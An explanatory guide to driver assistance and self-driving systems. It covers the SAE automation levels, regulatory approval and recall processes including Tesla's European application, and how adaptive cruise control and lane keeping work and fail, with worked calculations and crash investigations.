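# Driver assistance and self-driving systems: how they differ and how to judge what each can do

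## Driver assistance, automated driving and research systems: the basic terms

A driver assistance system helps a human who is still driving. An automated driving system does the driving itself, on the roads and in the conditions its developer has chosen, and the people in the car need not watch the road while it drives. The two differ in what the human has to do. Both can steer, brake and accelerate, so a passenger may see no difference for many miles.

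At the end of 2026, most carmakers offer at least some models with driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time. Nobody yet sells a driverless car to private buyers, as Mueller notes in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Driverless cars carry passengers, parcels and freight, but only in commercial services.

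The usual terms come from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), appeared in September. It has new short descriptions of the levels but explains the roles of human and system in almost the same words as the 2021 edition.

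### One trip in four cars

An example trip starts with an hour on the motorway and ends with fifteen minutes on city streets. On the motorway, traffic slows to a crawl, and further on a van has stopped with two wheels in the lane. The city has traffic lights and cyclists, and roadworks block one street.

The first car has adaptive cruise control. It holds the speed the driver sets or slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle in front, so it will usually slow with the queue. The driver steers throughout, deals with the van, and does nearly everything in the city.

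The second car also has lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist combine the two functions. The driver does less steering and pedal work but still has to watch the road as closely as before, because the system may not respond to the van. Mueller adds that this technology typically works only on faster roads, so the driver will probably have to take over at the exit.

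The third car has a supervised city-driving system, which keeps working after the exit, following the route, stopping at lights and making turns. One example is MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "point-to-point" system from Mercedes-Benz. Its US launch begins with an early access programme in selected Californian cities in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in the November *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The human is the driver throughout and must always be ready to brake or steer, even if the system completes the whole trip without a correction. Safety depends on whether the human can intervene effectively when necessary, which, as Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, is "easier said than done".

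The fourth car is a driverless taxi. Its passenger does none of the driving. The automated driving system and the company that runs it are responsible for dealing with the van, the cyclists and the roadworks. If the system cannot find a way past the roadworks, a person in a remote centre may suggest a new path, which the system then drives. SAE International calls this remote assistance. If the remote person steers and brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation. The trip may also be unavailable from the start, because the motorway lies outside the company's service area.

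### Driving task, fallback and operational design domain

SAE International's term for the work of driving is the "dynamic driving task". It comprises:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching for objects and events, recognising them and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change
- signalling to others with lights, indicators and horn.

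The driving task does not include choosing the destination, departure time or route, so a navigation system that picks the route does none of it.

A driver assistance system can handle steering and speed well, and these are the visible parts of driving. Watching the road and responding to events are harder to observe from outside. Adaptive cruise control does a little of this, since it detects the vehicle ahead. But SAE International describes all Level 1 and Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection and response, so there are events that they cannot recognise or cannot respond to. The driver has to handle these events, and has to watch the whole time because the driver cannot know beforehand which ones the system will miss.

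Fallback is the response when the system cannot continue, either because something has failed or because the car is about to leave the conditions the developer designed the system for. A human takes over, or the car brings itself to a safe stop. SAE International calls this stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition". A driverless taxi with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, move to the shoulder, park and call for help. In a worse case, it might have to stop in its lane.

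The time a human has to take over varies a great deal. If a camera fails in a car with lane centering, the system may switch off at once, and the driver must steer immediately. A Level 3 system, which does the whole driving task but relies on a human as fallback, has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the human to take over. If that period is five seconds, a car at 70 mph travels roughly 156 metres while the human looks up, understands the scene and takes the wheel.

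The user of a Level 3 car does not have to watch the road during normal operation, but must be able to notice an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. The system does not give an alert for some failures. If a tyre bursts, for example, the user is expected to notice the car pulling to one side and respond.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and places in which a system is designed to work. One system's domain might be slow traffic on motorways in fair weather with clear lane markings. Another's might be a single military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. All the conditions must be met at the same time, so a motorway system limited to fair weather is outside its domain in heavy rain, even on a motorway it is designed for.

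Developers must design Level 3 and Level 4 systems to check these limits and to operate only within them. SAE International does not require this of driver assistance systems. The driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on, and the fact that it switches on does not confirm that the road is suitable.

The domain also determines how hard the task is. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the description of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everyone else away. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder technical task despite its lower level.

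### The six levels

The table shows the division of work at each level while the system is on. The roles follow J3016, and most of the examples come from SAE International's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous; it may warn or step in briefly | Human driver | Human driver | Automatic emergency braking |
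| 1 | Steering or speed | Human driver | Human driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steering and speed | Human driver | Human driver | Adaptive cruise control with lane centering; supervised city driving |
| 3 | The whole driving task, within stated conditions | System | Human, after an alert or an evident malfunction | Traffic jam system |
| 4 | The whole driving task and the fallback, within stated conditions | System | System | Local driverless taxi |
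| 5 | The whole driving task and the fallback, wherever a human could reasonably drive | System | System | None exists |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, summarizes the human's role at each level in its *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3, the system drives and the human must be available to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, "you ride". The largest change for the person in the driver's seat therefore comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the duty to monitor ends.

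Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because cars at both levels may ask the occupant to drive, though for different reasons. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which the person must do so to reach the destination. A Level 3 car may need the human to take over to avoid danger, so sleeping in it is a misuse of the system. A Level 4 car may ask the occupant to drive at the end of the motorway, for instance, but if the occupant is asleep, the car stops safely by itself and the trip is delayed.

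Three rules help in applying the table.

- A level belongs to the function that is switched on, and not to the car. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway system and Level 4 valet parking, and it is at Level 0 whenever the human drives without any of them.
- The level depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the human, whatever the human actually does. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver, and is neglecting the job.
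- There are no fractions. The trade uses "Level 2+" for systems that do more than ordinary Level 2 systems, such as allowing hands off the wheel for short periods, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*. If the human must supervise, the system is at Level 2.

The levels describe roles and do not measure how well a system drives. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider criticisms of the levels.

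### Continuous assistance and emergency functions

Automatic emergency braking briefly applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted, and the driver then carries on. Adaptive cruise control works for as long as it is on. J3016 covers only continuous, or "sustained", operation, because only that changes the driver's role. Driving automation therefore excludes emergency braking, electronic stability control and all warnings. It also excludes old-fashioned cruise control, because that holds a speed but does not respond to other vehicles.

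Product names often obscure this distinction. In J3016, "lane keeping assistance" means a brief correction when the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, and it counts as an emergency function. Lane centering steers continuously and is at least Level 1. In everyday use, "lane keeping" can mean either. The common abbreviation ADAS (advanced driver assistance systems) covers warnings, emergency braking and cruise control, and SAE International considers it too imprecise for technical definitions.

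The distinction matters when judging safety evidence, because a car usually has both kinds of function and their safety records differ. Mueller cites a 2017 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino in which forward collision warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes in half, while the warning alone cut them by 27%. IIHS found no crash reduction from Level 2 systems beyond that from the crash avoidance features in comparable cars. The braking result therefore doesn't support a seller's claims about a system that steers.

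Emergency braking is also far more widespread. Twenty carmakers, which account for 99% of US light vehicle sales, have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. A US rule with stricter requirements is due to apply to nearly all new vehicles in that weight range from September 2029, though NHTSA wants to move the date to 2031. An automated driving system has no separate emergency braking feature of this kind, because braking for a hazard is part of the driving task.

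### Three meanings of "research-grade"

A driving stack is the set of sensors, computers and software that turns what a car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. People call a stack "research-grade" when its developers built it to achieve or study full self-driving. The phrase covers three different things.

**Academic and open-source software.** Universities and open-source projects develop driving software, known as stacks, to test ideas and share methods. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical stack as a chain of separate modules, a growing number of which use artificial intelligence, whereas several simple driver assistance systems need none. The paper is part of AUTOtech.agil, a research project with German government funding. Autoware is a well-known open-source stack, and TIER IV, the Japanese company behind much of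 its development, was still active in the field in November 2026. Outsiders can inspect and modify such software, but its publication does not mean that it is ready to carry the public. Whoever installs it in a car must do that preparation.

**Company test fleets.** Companies test their own self-driving systems on public roads, usually with a trained safety driver who supervises and can take over. In 2016 Uber let selected customers in Pittsburgh ride in its test cars. PlusAI is currently developing SuperDrive for factory-built Level 4 heavy trucks. Walford (2026), in the August *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that PlusAI aims for commercial deployment in 2027 and put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The percentage is PlusAI's own measure of progress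 towards that argument, not a success rate on the road.

Under J3016, a system designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 during testing, even though a safety driver watches it and corrects its mistakes. The statement that a company "is testing Level 4 trucks" therefore describes what the trucks are designed to do, and they may never have driven without a human ready to intervene.

Vehicles in **deployed driverless services** are in driverless operation, which means that nobody on board is a driver or a fallback, whether or not there are passengers. Waymo opened its driverless ride service in the Phoenix area on 8 October 2020 and has since expanded to cities such as San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Mueller's overview, with news up to December 2026, also names Zoox and Nuro among the companies in this field. US states that allow a vehicle to run without a licensed driver generally require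 that it can reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping on the shoulder. These services began as research but are now commercial products that sell rides rather than cars.

Results from one of these settings do not carry over to another without further evidence. University software may do well on recorded drives without ever having controlled a car in traffic. A test fleet may have an excellent crash record partly because its safety drivers are skilled. A driverless service has no safety driver, but its record covers only the streets and conditions in which it operates.

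### Two questions for every claim

Judging any system in this field requires knowing which parts of the driving task it performs, where, and how reliably. It also requires knowing who must notice and deal with everything the system does not handle, whether that is a driver, a person on standby, or the company, using its equipment and remote staff. J3016 defines this responsibility only in the technical sense, and legal responsibility depends on local law.

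Suppose an owner reports that a car crossed the city without anyone touching the wheel. This is some evidence on the first question, for one route on one day, but none on the second, because the owner may have been required to watch the road throughout and may have been ready to brake at every junction.

The answer to the second question also determines where a complaint goes. If a supervised car speeds past a school, the driver is usually responsible. A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible. Walford (2026) reported in the October *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that NHTSA was reviewing a petition that month that treated alleged speeding by Tesla robotaxis in school zones as a possible vehicle defect.

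## What product names, automation levels and official approvals tell you

Most people first learn about a driving system from its product name, its SAE level and some kind of official permission. These labels are good evidence of who is responsible for the driving, but not of how well the system drives.

### The SAE level records the maker's intention

The maker assigns the level, because the level depends on the role the maker designed for the human. J3016 does not require a test by an outside body. SAE International's older summary, *Automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative".

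Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes turns, changes lanes and handles roundabouts while a driver watches. Tesla classes it as Level 2 in *Article 39*, a filing in support of European approval, and argues that the level reflects the intended division of roles, "not the system's technological capability". The filing cites J3016's statement that the levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication.

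Tesla interprets the standard correctly, and this interpretation also benefits the company because it can present an advanced system while the driver remains responsible. A Level 2 system is therefore not necessarily weak. But being able to perform many manoeuvres does not show that a Level 2 system could operate without its driver, because the maker has not promised that it can.

An airport shuttle on an enclosed track is at Level 4 even though it never changes lanes or turns at a junction, both of which a good Level 2 car does routinely.

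### Names and advertising

Product names have no technical definition. Regulators take an interest in them because drivers who overestimate a system based on its name may watch the road less.

In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla had misled consumers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to correct its marketing instead. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences. The case was about what customers would understand from the names, so the DMV did not have to decide how well the cars drove.

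In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve certain terms for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. It also creates an offence of marketing other vehicles in a way likely to make people think those vehicles can drive themselves.

The European rule is part of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving supervised systems. It bars manufacturers from describing a system to customers in a way that would mislead them about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. According to its introduction, marketing should also avoid terms that national authorities have deemed misleading.

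Germany's transport ministry took that view of "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla offered to change the name (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Earlier, when the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, announced its approval of "Full Self Driving Supervised", it had to explain in the same text that a car with this system "is not self-driving".

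Changing a system's name does not change its software. Tesla did change its European software in the same period, but a buyer would have to learn that from the list of technical changes.

### Self-certification and type approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA checks vehicles once they are in use, but the agency does not approve models before they go on sale. An advertisement that calls a driver assistance system "NHTSA-approved" is therefore wrong, and a system can be on sale without any official having tested it.

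In the European Union, an authority such as RDW must examine a vehicle type and approve it in advance. RDW issues about 50,000 of these type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components, which include driver assistance systems.

RDW also warns that Tesla's European and American cars run different software versions that are "not comparable one-to-one". An American owner's video is therefore weak evidence of how a Tesla drives in Europe.

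### What approval under UN Regulation 171 covers

Regulation 171 has been in force since September 2024. It applies to "driver control assistance systems", which it treats as Level 2.

Its requirements are worded in three ways. "Shall" means that the system must always do something. "Shall aim to" means that the system should generally succeed, though circumstances may prevent it. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that an authority checks mainly by examining the design. When the system detects a risk of collision, it "shall aim to" avoid the collision or make it less severe, so an approved system can fail to prevent a crash and still comply.

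The manufacturer also declares the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions within which it is designed to help. If the system cannot detect some of these boundaries, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that this does not make the car unsafe. The regulation relies on the driver for much of the rest, so an approval is a judgement about the system when used by an attentive driver.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a separate regulation for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it is built around a safety case. When a company announces a UN approval, readers can check which regulation applies, because under Regulation 171 a human is driving.

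### Tesla's European application

Tesla's system did not meet all the requirements of Regulation 171, so the company asked for five exemptions. Its requests refer to a later version of the regulation, the 01 series of amendments. The right-hand column gives the corresponding rules from the original text to show what kind of limit each request concerns.

| What Tesla asked for | Rule in the original Regulation 171 |
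|---|---|
| On motorways, to start manoeuvres by itself and leave out requests to hold the wheel, if it can monitor the driver visually | A request to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or at most 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| The same on all other roads | The same |
| To start manoeuvres whatever driver state it detects, even during a warning | No new manoeuvre while the system is warning an inattentive driver |
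| To exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | At most 3 m/s² for cars, with more allowed only under set conditions |
| To exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic | No default setting that keeps the car above the detected limit |

A car at 50 km/h reaches the fourth limit, 3 m/s², on a bend with a radius of about 64 metres.

Tesla's first explanation for the mismatch is not very convincing. Tesla says its software learns from human driving and so does not suit "rules-based, deterministic regulations". But UNECE intended the regulation to be neutral between technologies, and the five requests concern the driver's hands and attention, cornering and speed, which a regulator can assess without considering how the software is built.

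**The exemption procedure.** Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows a national authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is equally safe. The approval is provisional and at first applies only in that country, though other member states may recognise it. Approval for the whole Union needs a vote of the member states in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. In March 2024 the committee used this procedure to approve hands-off systems from Ford and BMW, according to *EU approves 'hands off' level 2 driving systems despite safety fears* (2024) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for safer roads.

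The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than eighteen months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and its experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Outsiders cannot repeat the assessment because RDW keeps some of the material confidential for commercial reasons. RDW now requires Tesla to submit safety reports monthly instead of yearly.

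In its original April announcement, RDW described Tesla's system as "safer than other driver assistance systems". Its June explanation made the more modest claim that the system is "at least as safe", which is closer to what Article 39 requires. Both claims compare the system with other driver assistance systems, not with a careful driver who uses none.

**National recognition.** Lithuania and Estonia were among the first countries to accept the Dutch approval. Finland followed in November, and Italy is the most populous country to have accepted it. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports twelve recognitions by 2 December. A country that recognises the approval can rely on RDW's work, so these do not represent twelve separate tests. A country may still add its own tests, as France announced in September that it would.

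ETSC sent its objections to the European Commission in April, in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). Citing IIHS, it saw no convincing evidence of safety benefits beyond those of compulsory features such as emergency braking. It asked how RDW had assessed drivers' overreliance over weeks and months of use, and how the system responds to a driver who is holding a phone. It also objected that the committee meets in private, although its decision could change the rules for every carmaker. Under Article 40, if the Commission authorises the system, it must then take steps to adapt the rules.

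ETSC relied partly on American investigations, and RDW's warning about different software is a fair reply on that point. But the warning applies equally to Tesla, whose filing rests largely on North American crash figures. The question about overreliance is harder to answer, because RDW's account of its tests describes roads, traffic and weather, but not what drivers do after months of trouble-free trips. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026), sent in June, added that Europe has no independent body to investigate these systems once they are in use.

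The newest amendments to Regulation 171, adopted in June 2026, allow a car to start manoeuvres by itself with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways, but the driver's hands must stay on the wheel on other roads, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. Tesla asked for hands-off driving on both. While experts were drafting the amendments, Norway's representative worried that they might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, and China's asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

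Speed became one of the main obstacles to approval. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the system's ability to ignore speed limits (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla has since cut the maximum margin above the limit from 50% to 10%, so where the limit is 50 km/h, the system can now go up to 55 km/h instead of 75. Jakobi adds that the margin resets to zero each time the car starts, that drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers are warned earlier than before.

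The committee will therefore consider a somewhat different system from the one RDW approved in April. In June, RDW reported 24 million kilometres driven in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but that was before the changes Tesla made in the autumn.

The committee did not vote on approval at two earlier meetings, and the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December 2026. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The countries that have already accepted the system are too few to approve it alone, and most are small. Germany supports approval. On 4 December France's transport minister announced that France would also vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

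The outcome is still open. According to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, all the parties involved still thought technical changes were necessary. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months. If it approves the system, Tesla can offer it throughout the EU, but it will still be a Level 2 system with a responsible driver.

### Petitions, investigations and recalls

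Because American regulators act mainly after a car is on sale, much of the public information about faults comes from their investigations. Journalists often report every stage of an investigation as if it were the final conclusion.

Anyone may file a **petition** asking NHTSA to investigate a possible defect, and the agency then decides whether to do so. In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. At that point, the petition showed only that someone had complained and that the agency was considering the complaint.

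An **opened investigation** shows that NHTSA has seen enough to start asking questions. The first step is usually a preliminary evaluation. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one on about 2.88 million Teslas, after 58 reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, for instance by driving through red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

Dividing 2.88 million cars by 58 reports gives one report for roughly every 50,000 cars. This is not a failure rate, because it is based on the number of cars rather than the miles they drove with the system on. The true rate could be higher or lower, since many drivers who see a car run a red light never report it, and some of the reports may turn out to have another cause. The reports do show that the same kind of error came up often enough to need an explanation.

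If the concern persists, NHTSA can move to a more detailed engineering analysis. Case numbers start with PE for a preliminary evaluation and EA for an engineering analysis. ETSC described the red-light case, PE25012, as ongoing on 12 June 2026, eight months after it opened. A second case, EA26002, has reached the engineering analysis stage. It concerns whether the system detects when glare or something else impairs its cameras, and whether it then warns the driver. NHTSA may also close a case without a recall, which can mean that it found no defect or had too little evidence to prove one.

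A **recall** is much stronger evidence of a fault, because it means the manufacturer or NHTSA has determined that the vehicles have a safety defect or break a federal standard. The manufacturer must then provide a free remedy. For software, this is often a wireless update, so even a recall of two million cars may not require any garage visits. The number of cars recalled covers every car that may have the fault, including those that have never shown it.

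A recall does not prove that the fix works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix was enough.

### What to take from each label

- **Product name:** how the seller wants customers to think of the system. Look for the words "supervised" or "assisted", and then check the manual.
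- **SAE level:** whether the maker expects a human to watch the road. It cannot rank two systems by skill.
- **On sale in the United States:** the maker has certified the vehicle itself. Ask who else has tested the driving system.
- **European type approval:** an authority examined this version before sale. Check the regulation, any exemptions, the countries covered and later software changes.
- **Open investigation:** a possible fault that deserves attention. Check the stage and the date.
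- **Recall:** an identified defect or breach of a standard. Check whether the car has had the remedy and whether the regulator has questioned it since.

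## How adaptive cruise control and lane keeping work, and where they fail

Adaptive cruise control works mainly from the distance and speed of one vehicle ahead, and lane centering works mainly from two painted lines. This is usually enough information on a clear motorway, but most failures happen because the systems use so little else.

### From radar echo to target vehicle

The main sensor is usually a radar at the front of the car, according to *Operation principle of adaptive cruise control*, a page by the large supplier Bosch. The radar sends out radio waves and uses the delay of their echoes to measure the distance to an object. The change in the echoes' frequency shows how fast the gap is closing. Many cars add a camera, which is better at telling a vehicle from a road sign.

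The system calculates the speed of the object ahead by subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed. If the car travels at 30 m/s and the gap closes at 5 m/s, the object is moving at 25 m/s. If the gap closes at 30 m/s, the object is stationary.

The system then chooses which vehicle to follow, called the target vehicle. It estimates the car's path, for example from the steering angle or the lane lines, and normally picks the nearest moving vehicle on that path. The car then drives at the driver's set speed or the speed needed to keep its distance from the target, whichever is lower. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out this basic strategy in *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the voluntary standard for adaptive cruise control, better known as ISO 15622.

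### The time-gap rule

Most systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance to the target grows with speed. Engineers also considered a constant distance, but studies in the mid-1990s showed that it cannot keep a line of cars stable, as *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) recounts. The usual rule has two parts:

desired gap = d0 + h·v

acceleration = k1·(actual gap − desired gap) + k2·(speed of target − v)

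- **v** is the car's own speed, in metres per second.
- **d0** is the gap the car leaves when both vehicles are standing still, in metres.
- **h** is the time gap, in seconds. The driver usually chooses it from a few settings.
- **k1** determines how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap.
- **k2** determines how strongly it responds to a difference in speed.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with h = 1.5 s and d0 = 5 m, the desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 30 = 50 metres. Suppose the actual gap is 48 metres and the target is 2 m/s slower. If k1 and k2 are both 0.5, the acceleration is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −2 m/s², which is moderate braking.

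ISO sets the shortest permitted time gap at 0.8 seconds and requires at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds at speeds above 8 m/s. At 30 m/s, a 0.8-second gap leaves only 24 metres to the vehicle ahead.

The time gap also affects the cars behind. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) simulates nine cars with adaptive cruise control behind a leader that slows down, with k1 and k2 both set to 0.5. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, each car brakes more than the one in front. With a time gap of 3.2 seconds, the disturbance dies out along the line.

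*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (Tordeux, Lebacque and Lassarre, 2019) gives a general stability condition. For the rule above, it becomes k1·h² + 2·k2·h > 2, so with these gains the time gap must be longer than about 1.24 seconds. Delays make stability harder to achieve. The paper puts the delay of real systems at 0.5 to 1 second, and in one common version of the rule the time gap must be more than twice the delay. A driver far back in such a line may therefore feel hard braking even if the first car slowed only a little.

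### A stopped car 100 metres ahead

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s when the system first recognises a stopped car 100 metres ahead. To stop from speed v within a distance d, the car needs constant braking of v²/2d, which here is 900/200 = 4.5 m/s².

This is more than ISO 15622 recommends at that speed. According to Tordeux and colleagues, the braking limit falls from 5 m/s² at low speeds to 3.5 m/s² at high speeds. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) defines these as below 5 m/s and above 20 m/s, using figures from an older standard that ISO merged into ISO 15622 in 2018. At 3.5 m/s², the car needs 129 metres to stop. It would hit the stopped car at roughly 50 km/h, even allowing for the higher limit as it slows.

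The time-gap rule alone would do worse. The gap is 50 metres longer than desired and the target is 30 m/s slower, so with both gains at 0.5 the rule gives 25 − 15 = +10 m/s², an acceleration. The set speed would prevent the car from speeding up, but the rule would not produce braking until the gap had shrunk to 80 metres. The rule is meant for following another vehicle, so designers have to add others for approaching a much slower one.

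Any delay before braking raises the figure quickly, because the car covers 30 metres every second.

| Braking starts | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| After 0.5 s | 85 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| After 1 s | 70 m | 6.4 m/s² |
| After 1.5 s | 55 m | 8.2 m/s² |
| After 2 s | 40 m | 11.3 m/s² |

In an emergency, a driver can brake at up to about 8.5 m/s². A driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds can therefore just stop in time, but one who takes 2 seconds cannot. Both reaction times are realistic. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away from the road for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, and those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, cites the study in *Fatal Crashes Between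 Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

The standard and the software limit how hard the system brakes, although the brakes themselves can do much more. This limit keeps the ride comfortable and reduces the danger to following traffic when the system brakes by mistake, but it leaves hard braking to the driver or another system.

Measurements on real cars show the same pattern. In *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) drove a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius behind a human driver who slowed sharply. All three cars appeared to have a braking limit that became stricter at higher speeds. The researchers also recorded a motorway incident in which traffic went from about 55 mph to a standstill in 10 seconds. The hardest braking was around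 5 m/s², almost double the limit observed in the three cars.

They then tested two limits on one car running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program, as it approached a vehicle waiting at a red light. The car stopped with the looser limit, but with the stricter one it was still moving at 10 m/s when the gap became unsafe and the driver had to take over. A test of one car at one junction cannot establish a failure rate, but it isolates the cause because only the limit changed.

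When this happens, the driver may feel the braking begin normally and then stop getting stronger while the gap keeps shrinking. Zhou and colleagues add, from their own experience, that some systems switch off when the gap closes very quickly.

### Why stationary vehicles are difficult

In the example, the system at least recognised the stopped car. Many systems do not respond to one at all at motorway speeds.

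A radar receives echoes from stationary signs, bridges and barriers as well as from vehicles. At long range, the system can't easily distinguish a car in the lane from a sign above it. If it braked for every doubtful echo, it would often brake unnecessarily with traffic close behind. Designers therefore filter out many stationary objects. ISO 15622 does not require systems to respond to them, and neither does the draft fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, which ISO's members are now reviewing.

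Ford made this choice for the Mustang Mach-E, an electric car with the BlueCruise system. The car's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph, according to NTSB. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph. The example's speed of 30 m/s is 67 mph, so this car would not have braked by either account. ISO says the owner's manual should tell drivers if a system is not designed to respond to stationary targets. Ford's manual contained general warnings but did not mention this threshold.

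In two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, Ford Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB found that the drivers had not been watching the road properly.

Data from the Philadelphia crash show that two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors were tracking a moving car that had just swerved out of the way. They registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet (15 metres) away. Stopping from 71 mph in that distance would require a deceleration of about 34 m/s², four times what a driver can achieve in an emergency.

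The NTSB calculated that the road layout allowed a view of at least 524 feet (160 metres), although the swerving car may have blocked part of it. From that distance, immediate braking at about 3.2 m/s² would have been enough. This is within the ISO limit, so earlier recognition and a different design choice could have helped without stronger braking.

Automatic emergency braking is supposed to help in such cases, but it did not activate in either crash. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect current systems that combine radar and camera data to detect a stationary car in such conditions with enough confidence to brake. The US rule on emergency braking, which has not yet taken effect, is more demanding. Mueller notes that it requires systems to brake automatically for a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph and to work in the dark.

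NHTSA's investigation found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash among Ford vehicles with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. These cover many kinds of problems, and the agency linked only six of the crashes to a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in the lane. But it saw a trend in the non-crash reports of drivers saying they expected the car to slow down and had to brake hard when it did not.

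A related failure occurs when the car being followed changes lanes and reveals a stopped car. Because the system has never detected the stopped car moving, it treats that car as a stationary object. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, from the manual for a 2022 Ram pickup, says the system will not react to the stopped car.

The car may even speed up, because it has lost its target and returns to the set speed. To the driver, it feels as if the road ahead has cleared. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* warns of this above about 30 km/h. Below that speed, the car brakes for the stationary vehicle. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* gives the same warning, which also covers Pilot Assist, a system that also steers.

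### From lane lines to steering

Lane keeping usually relies on a camera behind the windscreen. Software finds the lane lines in each image, converts their image positions into positions on the road, and fits a curve to each line. The intended path runs midway between the two curves. Some newer systems estimate a path directly from the image and do not need to find the lane lines separately.

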